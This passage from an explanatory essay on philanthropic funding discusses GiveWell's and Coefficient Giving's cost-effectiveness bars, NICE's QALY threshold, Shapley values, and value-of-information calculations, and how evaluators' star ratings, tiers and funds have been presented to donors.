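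A funder can also hold money back to keep its bar steady. In 2021 GiveWell planned to carry about $110m into the next year because it couldn't find enough programmes even at 5x to 8x. According to Devex (2021), a news outlet covering international aid, some groups feared this would send donors the wrong message. GiveWell later found it had miscalculated and carried over much less.

By 2024, GiveWell was holding money back as a regular policy. It entered that year with $527m and expected to grant about $300m. It defended the policy with a rough example in which spending $200m at 10x rather than 5x averts about 26,000 deaths instead of 13,000. Waiting is worth it only if the saved money later reaches better programmes, so the rule about last dollars applies between years as well as between programmes. With hindsight, some of the waiting looks like a mistake. A programme at 7x missed the 2024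 bar, but it would have done more good per dollar than the 6x programmes that GiveWell now accepts. GiveWell had little reason to expect its bar to fall, since in 2024 it wasn't counting on any further money from Open Philanthropy.

### Two funders and one bar

If two funders have the same aims, the last dollar each spends should do the same amount of good. Coefficient Giving has tried to apply this rule to its own grants and those it makes on GiveWell's recommendation.

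Coefficient Giving values averting a DALY at $100,000, so 2,000x means averting one for $50. Writing for the organisation in 2023, Berger and Oehlsen explained why its bar for global health and wellbeing had risen from 1,100x–1,200x in July 2022 to just over 2,000x. Its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had also decided to spend less on this area than planned, partly because it was finding more ways to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Finally, it had found more good opportunities through newer programmes, such as work on South Asian air quality, which raises the bar even when the budget stays the same.

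The higher bar affected GiveWell most because its returns diminish slowly. Spending on nets and medicines can grow a lot before its cost-effectiveness drops much, while research and advocacy tend to achieve a great deal with the first money and much less with the next. Suppose the last dollar spent on nets and the last dollar spent on research both have a cost-effectiveness of 8x, and each additional $10m lowers it by 0.1x for nets and 1x for research. A funder that gains $110m should give $100m to nets and $10m to research, which brings both to 7x. If it loses $110m instead, it should take $100m of the cut from nets.

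GiveWell's other donors add to the effect because they already fund many of its best programmes. Coefficient Giving's money therefore pays for those nearer the bar. Its support for GiveWell fell from $350m in 2022 to $100m a year, then rose to $175m for 2026. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's figure to $1 billion. It calls this increase a one-off surge, mainly because it expects much more future giving from Good Ventures and others.

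Making the last dollar given to each option do equal good requires a common unit of value, and Coefficient Giving and GiveWell don't have one. In 2023, Coefficient Giving thought its own last grants might be up to 30% better than GiveWell's, which was one reason it gave GiveWell less. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports a new comparison, in which the two organisations still agreed closely about GiveWell's grants but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight. It also updated its estimate of how much of GiveWell's good comes through health, which Coefficient Giving values more than GiveWell does. Together, these changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better and closed the gap.

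The exchange rate therefore moved by more than the difference it was meant to measure. The rule that the last dollar spent on each option should do equal good is sound, but funders can apply it only as precisely as they can compare their estimates. Coefficient Giving seems to accept this, since it was slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculation implied, in case it was biased towards its own work.

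The two organisations also use their bars differently. Berger and Oehlsen describe GiveWell as close to having one list of grants, sorted by cost-effectiveness, that it funds until the money runs out. Coefficient Giving sets annual budgets for its programme staff, and had already promised them about 75% of its projected 2024 spending on its own global health and wellbeing work, so Berger and Oehlsen expected some grants to fall below the bar. Fixed budgets for separate areas have the same drawback as the even split of $40m, because the last dollar may achieve 8x in one area and 6x in another.

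### What England pays for a QALY

NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY is also a funding bar, but because it is a price, a higher number means a looser bar. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the price should equal what the health service pays for its last QALY, since a new medicine takes money from other care. NICE agrees in principle in its manual, but its original range came from early judgement rather than data and was well above Claxton's estimate of about £13,000. The health department uses £15,000 when it assesses the effects of its policies, as *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out.

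The government announced the rise to the present range in December 2025. In *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Gillian Merron (2026) explained that the government had agreed to the rise as part of a trade deal with the United States. GiveWell, by contrast, loosened its bar because it expected more money. Unless the health service gets enough money to cover the change to NICE's bar, other patients will get less care. A government can't freely choose both the budget and the bar, because setting one determines the other.

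Suppose the health service spends another £1 billion a year on new medicines at £30,000 per QALY. Patients who take them gain about 33,000 QALYs, but if the money comes from care that produces a QALY for £13,000, other patients lose about 77,000. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite a higher estimate of nearly 120,000 QALYs lost and 4,500 extra deaths a year, which implies that the lost care costs about £8,300 per QALY. They add that companies may raise prices to the new limit, in which case patients gain nothing from the extra money.

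Supporters expect the change to give patients more treatments and encourage drug companies to invest in Britain. NICE, which already recommends 91% of the treatments it assesses, expects to approve three to five more a year. It considers the level of health spending a matter for the government. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues think the economic benefits are largely unproven. The case for the rise seems to depend on those benefits, because the health losses are larger than the health gains in every calculation above.

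NICE doesn't treat the range as a strict cutoff. In *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014) examined NICE decisions up to the end of 2011. They split 229 appraisals into 763 decisions, each about one treatment for one group of patients, and modelled the roughly 430 that had a usable cost per QALY.

| Cost per QALY | Chance that NICE rejects the treatment |
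|---|---|
| £27,000 | 25% |
| £40,000 | 50% |
| £52,000 | 75% |

Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of NICE's decisions. At the same cost per QALY, NICE was more likely to approve treatments for cancer or for muscle and joint disease, and less likely to approve those for lung disease. The gradual fall in approval rates as cost per QALY rises may partly reflect gaps in the records, since nearly half the decisions listed more than one cost per QALY and the researchers couldn't tell which one the committee had relied on. They think this may explain about two thirds of their model's wrong predictions. Still, a gradual fall is reasonable when estimates are noisy and committees also consider how certain the evidence is and how ill the patients are.

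It is too early to know how the new range has changed decisions. *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, by Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, compared 12 approvals under the new range with 13 under the old one. Four of the 12 were at the upper end of the range or above it, as were two of the 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Who else would pay?

Our example treated room for more funding as known, but in practice it depends on how hard someone has looked. Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell to find about $430m of grants at 8x or better in 2022, then raised the figure to at least $600m in its *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (2022). GiveWell found more by encouraging charities to expand into neglected places and by filling gaps that other funders had left. Its research team has since grown from 38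 people to 79 in two years.

Even experienced funders can misjudge how much money can be put to use. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving thought practical limits would probably stop GiveWell from spending all of its $175m in 2026. By July, GiveWell had committed over $400m from all its donors. Coefficient Giving now asks whether there will be enough concrete plans, and enough people to carry them out, to absorb billions of dollars of new giving.

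Other funders also change what a donation achieves. Suppose the funder with $30m is paying for C, A and part of B, and a separate donor gives $1m to C. The funder now needs to give C only $4m, so it moves the spare $1m to B. The donor chose a 9.5x programme, but the donation's net effect is an extra $1m for B, at 7.07x. A gift to A or B would have had the same effect. If large funders adjust like this, a small donor gains little by choosing carefully among programmes those funders already plan to fund. GiveWell acknowledges a similar effect among its own funds, where a gift restricted to top charities can free other money for different grants.

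The adjustment is rarely complete, because funders don't always notice each other's gifts or react to them. GiveWell's 15% deduction for the Nigerian nets is an estimate of this partial effect.

The same reasoning applies to people who advise donors. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* (abrahamrowe, 2025) compares two ways of redirecting $1m. Moving it from a programme that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105 gains 10 million units, the same as moving it from a programme that does no good to one that does 10 units per dollar. In our example, if the funder with $30m pays for C, the gain is 9.5 − 7.07, or about 2.4x, because the money would otherwise have gone to B. If a foundation that usually achieves 1x pays for C instead, the gain is 8.5x.

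Caroline Mills, a fundraiser, replied that most philanthropists have personal reasons for their choices and rarely change them, so the larger gain may be much harder to get. Rowe also accepts that moving money between two excellent programmes is worth a lot if even excellent programmes differ greatly.

### Benefits that come in lumps

All of these calculations assume that a little more money does a little more good. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that this is false for many charities, especially those trying to change institutions or customs. They accept it for mosquito nets, since each additional net protects about as many people as the one before. They object to "myopic marginalism", the practice of predicting what the next dollar will do from what recent dollars did.

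One example is a rock that only two farmers together can move. The first farmer to arrive has no effect, and the rock moves once the second joins. An employer with a field of such rocks would never hire a second worker if the decision depended on what the first achieved alone.

Some customs work in a similar way. Families may continue a harmful practice such as female genital mutilation because an uncut daughter would struggle to marry while other families still follow it. The first families to stop may be worse off. Once enough have stopped, the pressure disappears and the rest follow quickly. This happened in China, which abandoned foot-binding within a generation after practising it for about a thousand years. A campaign could therefore show no benefit for years and then a huge one.

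Suppose a campaign needs exactly $10m to succeed, and success does as much good as $120m spent at the benchmark, so the whole campaign is worth 12x. After $5m it has achieved nothing, so under myopic marginalism the next dollar is worth 0x. Once $9m has been spent, the last $1m appears to be worth 120x. The rule that the last dollar should do equal good in every option also fails. A funder with $10m and two such campaigns could satisfy it by giving $5m to each, since the last dollar would do equally little in both, but neither campaign would succeed.

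Côté and Steuwer suggest the *Shapley value* as the remedy in principle. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add on arrival, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could arrive. Each farmer arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets credit for half a rock. If ten donors give $1m each to the campaign, each completes it in a tenth of the orders and gets credit for 12x, which is the right number to compare with the bar.

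Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve. For a water treatment plant, engineers can estimate the fixed cost, and a funder can treat the plant as a single large option. But nobody knows in advance how many families must abandon a custom before the rest follow. Past cases are few, the number may vary with local religion and marriage customs, and people can reasonably disagree about which cases are similar enough to learn from. Côté and Steuwer therefore think the Shapley value is impractical where it is most needed. They conclude that evaluators are much less able to distinguish the best charities from good ones than they claim, and that a low score is no reason to think a charity ineffective if the method can't detect lumpy benefits.

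They are right that zero past benefit is weak evidence about such a campaign, but a funder still has to put a value on it. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be at any whole million from $1m to $10m. The first $1m then has a one-in-ten chance of success and is worth 12x. If there is also a 50% chance that no amount of money would work, the first $1m is worth 6x, which is GiveWell's present bar. If that chance is 90%, it is worth 1.2x. A campaign that had spent its first few million without success would have the same record in all three cases.

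## When it pays to buy more evidence before choosing

A funder who can't tell whether a campaign is worth 12x or 1.2x may be able to pay someone to find out. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. It can be high for a programme with weak evidence, so such a programme may be worth studying even if it shouldn't get most of the money.

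### What the truth about A and B is worth

Suppose a funder has $10m to give to either A or B, and C already has all the money it can use. After the correction for noise, the estimate for A is 9.0x with a remaining standard error of 1.79, and the estimate for B is 7.07x with a remaining standard error of 3.71. If the funder chooses now, it picks A and expects 9.0x.

Now suppose the funder could learn the true values, a and b, before choosing. They would keep A unless B turned out better, in which case they would gain the difference. They can therefore expect

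9.0 + E[max(0, b − a)],

where E means the expected value. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, B's lead over A also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 7.07 − 9.0 = −1.93, and its standard deviation is √(1.79² + 3.71²), or about 4.12. B is better about 32% of the time, and when it is, it leads by about 2.7x on average. The expected gain is 0.32 × 2.7, or about 0.86, so a funder who knows the truth can expect about 9.86x.

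Research costs money that could have gone to a programme. If it costs c million dollars, the funder breaks even when

(10 − c) × 9.86 = 10 × 9.0,

which gives c ≈ 0.87. Spending $0.87m to learn the truth would leave the funder exactly as well off as guessing, so the research has to cost less than that to be worth buying.

| What the funder learns first | Chance of switching to B | Expected good per dollar | Break-even cost |
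|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 9.00x | $0 |
| The truth about A | 14% | 9.13x | $0.14m |
| The truth about B | 30% | 9.71x | $0.73m |
| The truth about both | 32% | 9.86x | $0.87m |
| One new study of B, standard error 5 | 19% | 9.23x | $0.25m |

Learning B's true cost-effectiveness is worth about five times as much as learning A's, because B's is more uncertain. But a real study would leave some uncertainty. The one in the last row is twice as precise as the existing evidence on B, which would take about four times as many people, and it is worth only about a third as much as certainty about B. Because the funder would combine its result with what they already believed, the study would have to put B above about 12.5x before B overtook A.

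Information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the choice. If a cheap survey could only move the estimate for B to somewhere between 6x and 8x, the funder would pick A regardless of the result. D is very unlikely to beat A, so learning its exact cost-effectiveness would be worth only about $5,500.

The break-even cost also grows with the amount of money a result could redirect. If A and B could each use $100m, knowing the truth about both would be worth up to $8.7m.

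### Perfect information about GiveWell's charities

Nolan and colleagues did this calculation for five of the charities GiveWell recommended in 2022. Giving everything to whichever charity came out best in each run of their Monte Carlo simulation would have averaged about 20.5x, compared with about 18x for giving everything to Helen Keller Intl. They concluded that even perfect information about all five would not justify spending more than 11.25% of GiveWell's budget.

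Nearly all of that value came from New Incentives. Studying it alone was worth up to 10.3% of the budget, compared with 0.75% for Helen Keller Intl, 0.4% for the Against Malaria Foundation and nothing for Malaria Consortium or GiveDirectly. New Incentives had a wide enough range that it could easily have been better than Helen Keller Intl, while the top of Malaria Consortium's range was too low for any plausible finding to put it first.

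Nolan and colleagues estimated the value of researching individual inputs for only one charity, the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which is outside GiveWell's list and treats and helps prevent a serious childbirth injury. After a rough three-day analysis, they put it close behind Helen Keller Intl and found that perfect information about it was worth up to 17% of the budget. They then varied one input at a time, holding the rest at their averages, and found that the two most worth researching were the number of midwives the charity trains each year and the share of their careers that those midwives spend working elsewhere.

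Because real research reduces uncertainty without eliminating it, they suggest spending about a tenth of the ceiling, or roughly 1.1% of the budget. The one-tenth figure is a rule of thumb from Douglas Hubbard, a consultant. They also expect that modelling each country separately would raise the value of information, because GiveWell chooses locations as well as charities. They had treated very long tails in their results as mistakes and removed them, which probably lowered the estimated value of information, since much of the value of research comes from the chance of an extreme result.

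The calculation also accounts only for uncertainties included in the model. It made vitamin A look barely worth studying, but GiveWell later cut its estimate for Nigeria by more than half.

GiveWell spends far more than 1.1% on learning. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* reports 18 grants in 2025 "aimed specifically at getting more information", worth about $39m, or roughly 9% of the $418m that GiveWell approved that year. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since much of the $39m went to less well-understood programmes outside the top charities, and some of it paid for services as well as findings.

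### Paying for a study, and deciding against one

GiveWell (2022) granted $539,864 to Precision Development, a charity that sends advice to poor farmers' mobile phones, to plan an evaluation in three to five countries. GiveWell's rough estimate for the programme was 6x, but it was very unsure how large the effect was and whether it would carry over across countries. The evaluation was also meant to test additions such as weather forecasts and check whether bad advice left some farmers worse off.

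The possible spending was much larger than the cost of planning. Precision Development thought it could reach 30 million households within five years, which would cost $54m a year at $1.80 each. GiveWell had not checked the figure. It thought there was a 70% chance it would fund the evaluation by the end of 2022, and a 40% chance that, once it had the results, it would grant $30m or more by the end of 2026.

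According to GiveWell's *Precision Development (PxD)* (2023), GiveWell paid another $286,709 to finish planning the evaluation, then decided in March 2023 not to fund it. GiveWell also gave the charity $700,000 to keep running for a year while it looked for other funders. Because it paid for the planning first, GiveWell could turn down the evaluation before committing to a study of two or three years.

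GiveWell's funding bar had meanwhile risen from about 6x to 10x, which by itself would have made the evaluation much less valuable. Suppose the programme's true value followed a bell curve centred on 6x with a standard deviation of 3x. The programme would have an even chance of beating a 6x bar, and perfect information would add about 1.2x per dollar. With a 10x bar, the chance would fall to about 9% and the gain to about 0.13x. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, makes a similar point in GiveWell's podcast on vitamin A, saying that research matters most for programmes close to the bar.

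### Research on vitamin A

In 2024, 14% of the money GiveWell directed went to vitamin A. The trials of it are old, so GiveWell has paid for several attempts to learn more. GiveWell's *Busara* (2025) describes a $168,509 contract with Busara, a research organisation, to hold interviews and group discussions with officials, health workers and parents in Nigeria. The main question was how many children would get capsules without Helen Keller Intl's help. GiveWell had found this hard to learn directly, partly because charity staff and officials may tell a funder what they think it wants to hear. GiveWell estimated a 40% chance that the answers would change whether at least one location met its funding bar.

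A much smaller grant paid for a feasibility check. In 2024, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving asked for proposals for research that could affect GiveWell's grants. Armando Meier, an economist at the University of Basel, proposed a four-year study of a programme that added vitamin A to food. He wasn't sure the data could show an effect on child deaths, the outcome GiveWell most wanted to know about, so GiveWell paid $9,860 to find out (GiveWell, *University of Basel*, 2025).

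GiveWell thought there was a 40% chance that measuring deaths accurately would prove impossible, and a 50% chance that it would fund the full study by the end of 2026. If it funded the study, it saw a 60% chance that the results would enter its vitamin A model. The last two forecasts imply about a 30% chance that the $9,860 leads to a new number in the model. Even at those odds, $9,860 is cheap for a programme that receives tens of millions of dollars.

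### A survey that helped to decide a grant

GiveWell's funding of Fortify Health, a charity that helps Indian millers add iron to wheat flour, is the clearest case of new data affecting a grant. According to GiveWell, nobody knew how much of the flour people ate or who in each household ate it. GiveWell paid for a household survey in six Indian cities and used the findings in deciding to renew its support.

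Fortify Health reports that GiveWell's estimate for its work from 2022 to 2025 rose from 5x to 12x, and that the new grant was $10m. Other data may have contributed to the rise. But 5x was below every bar GiveWell had used since early 2022, so the programme would probably have lost its funding if the estimate had stayed at 5x.

### Learning by giving

When the United States cut foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell had to consider kinds of work it had never studied, such as clinics that treat many conditions at once. Hassenfeld raised the idea of funding one of these almost as an experiment, an approach GiveWell calls "learn by giving". Teryn Mattox, its research director, said in April 2025 that the aim was to make grants once it had a good enough answer and build in plenty of learning, instead of waiting for a perfect answer. GiveWell had by then granted about $18m in response to the cuts.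 By the end of the year it had made 25 such grants, worth about $53m.

GiveWell's *ALIMA* (2026) covers a $1.9m grant to a medical charity that supports about 16 health facilities in northern Cameroon, including in a camp of 80,000 displaced people. GiveWell decided in four to six weeks instead of the usual two to three months. Its main model estimated the grant's cost-effectiveness at 8x, below the bar of 10x. To reach the bar, the grant's other benefits had to be worth about as much as $380,000 given at 10x. GiveWell thought that benefits outside the model, such as helping to detect cholera outbreaks, were enough to make up the difference. It also expected to learn how to assess this kind of programme.

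GiveWell especially needed to know what share of patients would find care without the charity. It guessed 30%, and at 50% the programme would fall below GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar. Because the grant kept the clinics open, GiveWell couldn't directly observe what would have happened if they had closed. It planned to add interviews and monitoring data, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar districts that lost their clinics.

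Funders can learn more by making several grants together. GiveWell is paying organisations in countries including Somalia, Chad and Madagascar to run 12- to 18-month pilots of devices that add chlorine to piped water. Julie Faller, a programme director, said in a GiveWell podcast that seeing different versions side by side should show what works sooner than funding one organisation at a time. She also accepts that the pilots may show that the technology isn't ready.

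### When waiting costs too much

Grant money may sit unspent while the research is done. At GiveWell's 2022 discount rate of 4% a year, a two-year wait would cut the return from choosing between A and B with full knowledge from 9.86x to about 9.1x, and the break-even cost of the research from $0.87m to $0.12m. A funder with new money every year can avoid most of this loss by giving this year's money to A and using the findings for later grants.

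Studies can also run late and cost more than planned. In September 2023, GiveWell funded a large randomised trial of delivering a cheap diarrhoea treatment to people's homes in Bauchi, Nigeria. In November 2025 it added $299,369 for extra costs, which GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative* links to campaign delays of roughly eight months. Early results in 2026 showed that distributors had reached about 80% of households with young children and that more children were getting the treatment, but GiveWell was still deciding whether to pay for it on a larger scale.

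Quicker research usually gives weaker answers. GiveWell paid $200,808 for experts' forecasts of how many deaths water chlorination prevents. Forecasts are much faster to collect than results from a new trial, but they rely on existing evidence. In April 2025, GiveWell also paid $271,445 for a three-month study of how the aid cuts were affecting vaccination in Nigeria, the DRC and Madagascar, according to its *Results for Development (R4D)*.

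Sometimes even a three-month delay is too long. GiveWell's *CHAI* reports that GiveWell spent $842,400 in July 2025 on about 3 million malaria tests for Nigeria because it expected clinics to start running out in August. But acting fast also has risks. Earlier that year, GiveWell was rushing to fill a gap of more than $10m in malaria medicines when it heard that the American shipments were moving after all. The short wait had done no harm and had shown that the money wasn't needed.

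Research money also tends to go to things that can be measured. Meier's study looks at vitamin A in food, so GiveWell would have to guess how far the results apply to capsules. And as fewer children die, a trial must enroll more children to detect any effect. Training, outbreak monitoring and advice to governments are harder still to test, and a funder who waited for good evidence on them might never fund them. In Cameroon, GiveWell used its judgement to count such benefits, and without them the clinics would have fallen short of its bar.

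## How evaluators present graded results to donors

An evaluator's full assessment of a programme includes an estimate, a range, doubts and a limit on how much money the programme can use. Most donors want something much shorter. GiveWell has tried star ratings, tiers of charities and a choice of funds, and some donors have misread each of them.

### Stars

For a little over a year, GiveWell rated every charity it examined from zero to three stars, because its followers kept asking for a verdict they could use quickly. GiveWell's *Why charity ratings don’t work (as of now)* explained in September 2010 why the organization was about to stop.

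One problem was what to compare each charity with. Doctors Without Borders stood out among disaster relief organisations but not among global health charities. GiveWell had been rating charities within their own fields, which confused donors who wanted to help people as much as possible. A single scale would have confused donors who cared most about helping at home, because it would have put mediocre charities working in poor countries above the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income American mothers and which GiveWell thought outstanding.

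Star ratings also couldn't show whether a charity needed more money. Aravind Eye Care System, a network of Indian eye hospitals, did excellent work but had little use for more donations. A high rating would have attracted money that could do more elsewhere, and a low one would have looked like criticism and might have driven away its existing donors.

GiveWell gave zero stars to most charities because they published nothing substantial about their results. Many people thought this meant that GiveWell had judged their work bad. GiveWell had modeled its stars on the Michelin restaurant guide, in which even one star is a distinction, but the confusion persisted. If GiveWell had left these charities unrated, the lowest ratings would have gone to charities open enough for it to judge.

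A reader suggested replacing the stars with "give", "don't give" and "wait". Karnofsky answered that this would help with charities that had enough money but not with secretive ones. If charities could disclose nothing and still avoid the worst rating, every bad charity could protect itself by staying silent.

That is a good argument about incentives, but zero is a poor estimate of what a secretive charity achieves. Without evidence, the best guess is the prior mean, which is 5x for our invented programmes. A donor with a 6x bar shouldn't fund a charity estimated at 5x, but that doesn't mean the charity achieves nothing. The label "not recommended" fits both a charity that falls below the bar and one known to achieve nothing. GiveWell chose roughly this approach, keeping its ranked lists of recommended charities and no longer scoring the rest.

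### Top charities and standouts

For several years, GiveWell also had a second tier of "standout" charities. These ran programmes that might be extremely cost-effective, but GiveWell was less confident in them than in its top charities. It hoped the label would recognise good organisations and encourage others to go through its long reviews.

GiveWell (2021) ended its "standout charity" label in October 2021 because donors couldn't tell how standouts compared with its top charities. It had always advised people to give to the top charities, so a second list mainly distracted them. Its opinion of the nine standouts hadn't changed, and it recommended a parting grant of $100,000 for each. The change also affected other recommenders, such as The Life You Can Save, which bases its list on the work of outside evaluators and published *GiveWell is discontinuing their “standout charity” designation*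 to explain the change to donors.

An anonymous reader asked GiveWell why GiveDirectly remained a top charity at 1x when some standouts might do more good per dollar. GiveWell replied that the tiers differed in its confidence, not its estimates. It had exceptionally strong evidence for GiveDirectly and wasn't sure that the standouts did less good per dollar. A donor who took "top" to mean "most good per dollar" could therefore have chosen a charity with a lower expected value.

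Later evidence partly supports both the reader and GiveWell. In 2022, GiveWell put Precision Development, a former standout, at about 6x. But Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers, another former standout, turned out to have about a third of the users GiveWell had expected.

GiveWell concluded that the "standout" label had seldom been a major reason charities took part in its reviews, although it had made them more willing to let GiveWell publish private information. One reader worried about harm to the standout charities, since the Iodine Global Network, for example, seemed to depend on GiveWell's support for much of its income.

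### Why deworming left the list

In August 2022, GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* added four requirements for top charities. GiveWell had asked donors for feedback and concluded that most wanted programmes that were both highly cost-effective and fairly certain to work.

| New requirement | What it kept off the list |
|---|---|
| One grant of at least $10m, or several totalling at least $20m, and a year or more of support | Programmes that GiveWell had only recently begun to fund |
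| A high likelihood of substantial impact | Deworming |
| A case that rests mainly on the grant's direct effects | Precision Development, which GiveWell was funding mainly to learn |
| Funding gaps that meet the bar, then 10x | GiveDirectly |

GiveWell removed from its list the deworming programmes run by Evidence Action, Sightsavers, the SCI Foundation and the END Fund. It kept the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller Intl and New Incentives. GiveWell already counted only 13% of the income gain found in the Kenyan trial, and deworming still met its cost-effectiveness threshold because the pills were so cheap. But the list required a high likelihood of substantial impact, and deworming offered a small chance of a large gain. GiveWell stressed that its view hadn't changed and that it expected to keep funding deworming.

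Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC's Handling of Conflicting Funding Bars*, points out that GiveWell estimated in November 2021 that SCI was about 13 times as cost-effective as cash transfers (13x). GiveWell updated this to about 13.5x in January 2023. Its 2022 estimates for two charities that stayed on the list were lower, at about 11x for the Against Malaria Foundation and 9x for Malaria Consortium. The new list therefore left out a programme with a higher expected value than some it included.

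In *A Change in Designation, Not Evaluation*, Evidence Action told its supporters that GiveWell's list of top charities would now favour "surer bets" over expected value. Evidence Action had received more than $42m from GiveWell for deworming over nine years, and it understood that the change wasn't meant to reduce total funding.

In *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, Green (2022) reported the change for the news outlet Devex and asked in the headline whether the "worm wars" were back. That online dispute began in 2015, when researchers who reanalysed the Kenyan trial found errors and missing data. Green noted that GiveWell still considered deworming highly cost-effective. Even so, Eva Vivalt thought donations would shift towards the remaining top charities, and Grace Hollister of Evidence Action said its internal forecasts showed some effect on funding. Dan Stein, chief economist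 at the research organisation IDinsight, welcomed the change because GiveWell had called its charities the highest-impact in the world while also requiring a certain kind of evidence.

Experts warned Green that casual donors might see the new list, skip the explanation and assume that deworming had become less effective. Some GiveWell readers did misunderstand the list. One congratulated GiveWell on changing its mind about the evidence, and Miranda Kaplan replied that it hadn't. Another asked what GiveWell's research was worth if it couldn't find any new programmes that worked. But GiveWell had announced in the same post that it was considering about 350 new programmes, and that it estimated the cost-effectiveness of one, syphilis testing and treatment for pregnant women, at around 35x.

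GiveWell later became less confident in deworming, and in 2025 it was preparing to leave Kenya and Pakistan. It had already taken deworming off the list in 2022, when its opinion of deworming hadn't changed, so anyone who relied on the list alone would have missed the later loss of confidence.

### Choosing a fund

Along with the shorter list, GiveWell introduced the All Grants Fund for donors willing to support less certain programmes. Its older fund, which supports only top charities, was then called the Maximum Impact Fund. Donors found that name confusing because the new fund might well have more impact, so GiveWell renamed the older fund the Top Charities Fund in September 2022. The table combines GiveWell's guide to its funds with donation figures from its *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026.

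| Fund | What it pays for | Suits donors who | Raised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Charities Fund | The four top charities | Want high confidence | $126m |
| All Grants Fund | Any grant that meets the bar, including pilots, research and policy work | Accept more risk for more expected good | $154m |
| Unrestricted Fund | Anything, including GiveWell's own costs | Trust GiveWell's approach as a whole | $199m |

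GiveWell's *All Grants Fund* describes many of the fund's grants as less certain than those to top charities, but presents the grants together as the best use of additional money. Donors spread the risk by each paying for a share of many grants.

In 2022, GiveWell recommended the All Grants Fund above its other funds. From 2023 to 2025, it told donors to choose according to how much risk they would accept and how much they trusted GiveWell. In November 2026, it went back to recommending the All Grants Fund, because it expects to grant over $1 billion this year and wants to be able to move money wherever it is most useful.

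The choice of fund matters less than it seems, because a gift restricted to top charities can free GiveWell's flexible money for other grants. For example, the 2026 forum post *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* reports that the Top Charities Fund paid $57.9m of the $276m grant for nets in the DRC, and GiveWell's other funds and Coefficient Giving paid the rest. The post estimates that the grants such gifts now make possible average about 6x. A donor who chose the fund for its certainty may in effect have paid for less certain grants.

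Gifts restricted to top charities free up flexible money only while some of it is still going to those charities. In 2025, donors gave $126m to the Top Charities Fund, and the four top charities received $125m from all of GiveWell's funds and donors. If restricted gifts ever covered everything the top charities can use well, flexible gifts would clearly be more useful, especially since GiveWell says some of the $2.5 billion or more it hopes to spend on malaria from 2027 to 2032 could go to new organisations.

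The top charities also now receive a smaller share of the money GiveWell directs. They received 71% of it in 2022, but in 2025 other programmes received 71%, or $303m, the first time those programmes had received most of the money. The top charities received 59% less in 2025 than in 2024. GiveWell attributes the shift to what the top charities needed that year, not to any real change in its opinion of them. A donor who looked only at the list of four top charities in 2025 would have missed most of what GiveWell was funding.

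### Reporting what the money did

GiveWell also reports totals, which can mislead donors. In August 2026, GiveWell (2026) announced that the $427m it directed in 2025 would save about 86,000 more lives. Dividing the two figures gives about $5,000 per life, which is higher than the actual cost per life for grants meant mainly to prevent deaths, because the 86,000 covers only those grants while the $427m covers all grants.

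For its 2025 grants, GiveWell also published a chart of how much money went to programmes at each level of cost-effectiveness, leaving out some small grants that had no formal estimate. It put the average at about 16x, twice the 8x bar it was generally using. Readers can learn much more from this chart than from a list of names, because they can see how far above the bar most of the money went. But the chart covers past grants, and the next dollar in late 2026 may go to a programme near 6x. A donor who multiplied a new gift by 16 could therefore overstate its effect by a factor of more than 2.5.

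### "100x better than others"

Giving What We Can used to tell people that the best charities were often 100 times better than others. Its *Comparing effective giving to other forms of charitable donations* explains why it stopped. "Others" could mean a few charities or most of them, and some people concluded that effective charities were 100 times better than nearly all the rest, a stronger claim than Giving What We Can was willing to make. The comparison also ignored whether the best charity could use more money and didn't specify whose values defined "better".

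Giving What We Can now tells donors that they can "often have 100x more impact" by giving to the best charities. It suggests that several principles for choosing a charity could each multiply a donor's impact by about ten, so following two of them might multiply it by 100. It warns that the principles overlap, so people can't keep multiplying by ten for each one.

The new wording is more accurate because the gain depends on where the donor starts. A donor who switches from cash transfers to vitamin A does only six to eight times as much good, but one who switches from a charity that achieves almost nothing could do far more than 100 times as much. For well-known organisations such as Amnesty International, Giving What We Can says the multiple could be much more or much less than 100, because no impact-focused evaluator has assessed them. The word "often" is still hard to check because nobody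 knows how many donors start from a charity that is 100 times less cost-effective.

As of December 2026, Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice* still invites people to split a gift between a favourite charity and a top-rated one that experts say "can 100x your impact". It cites the survey by Caviola's team, but the experts in that survey compared the best charity with an average one, not with the donor's favourite.

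### Three bars and one badge

Sites that gather recommendations from several evaluators also have to decide how to handle differences in the evaluators' bars. In January 2023, Giving What We Can gave some charities a "top-rated" badge, relying on evaluators such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. GiveWell's bar was 10x cash, while Founders Pledge recommended anything at least as good as cash. Kaufman asked Giving What We Can how it combined the two and learned that it used its own unpublished bar of about 3x cash. The table shows the results for three charities.

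| Charity | Estimate, in multiples of cash | Above 3x? | Badge in January 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly | 1 | no | no |
| Iodine Global Network | at least 3, according to Founders Pledge | yes | yes |
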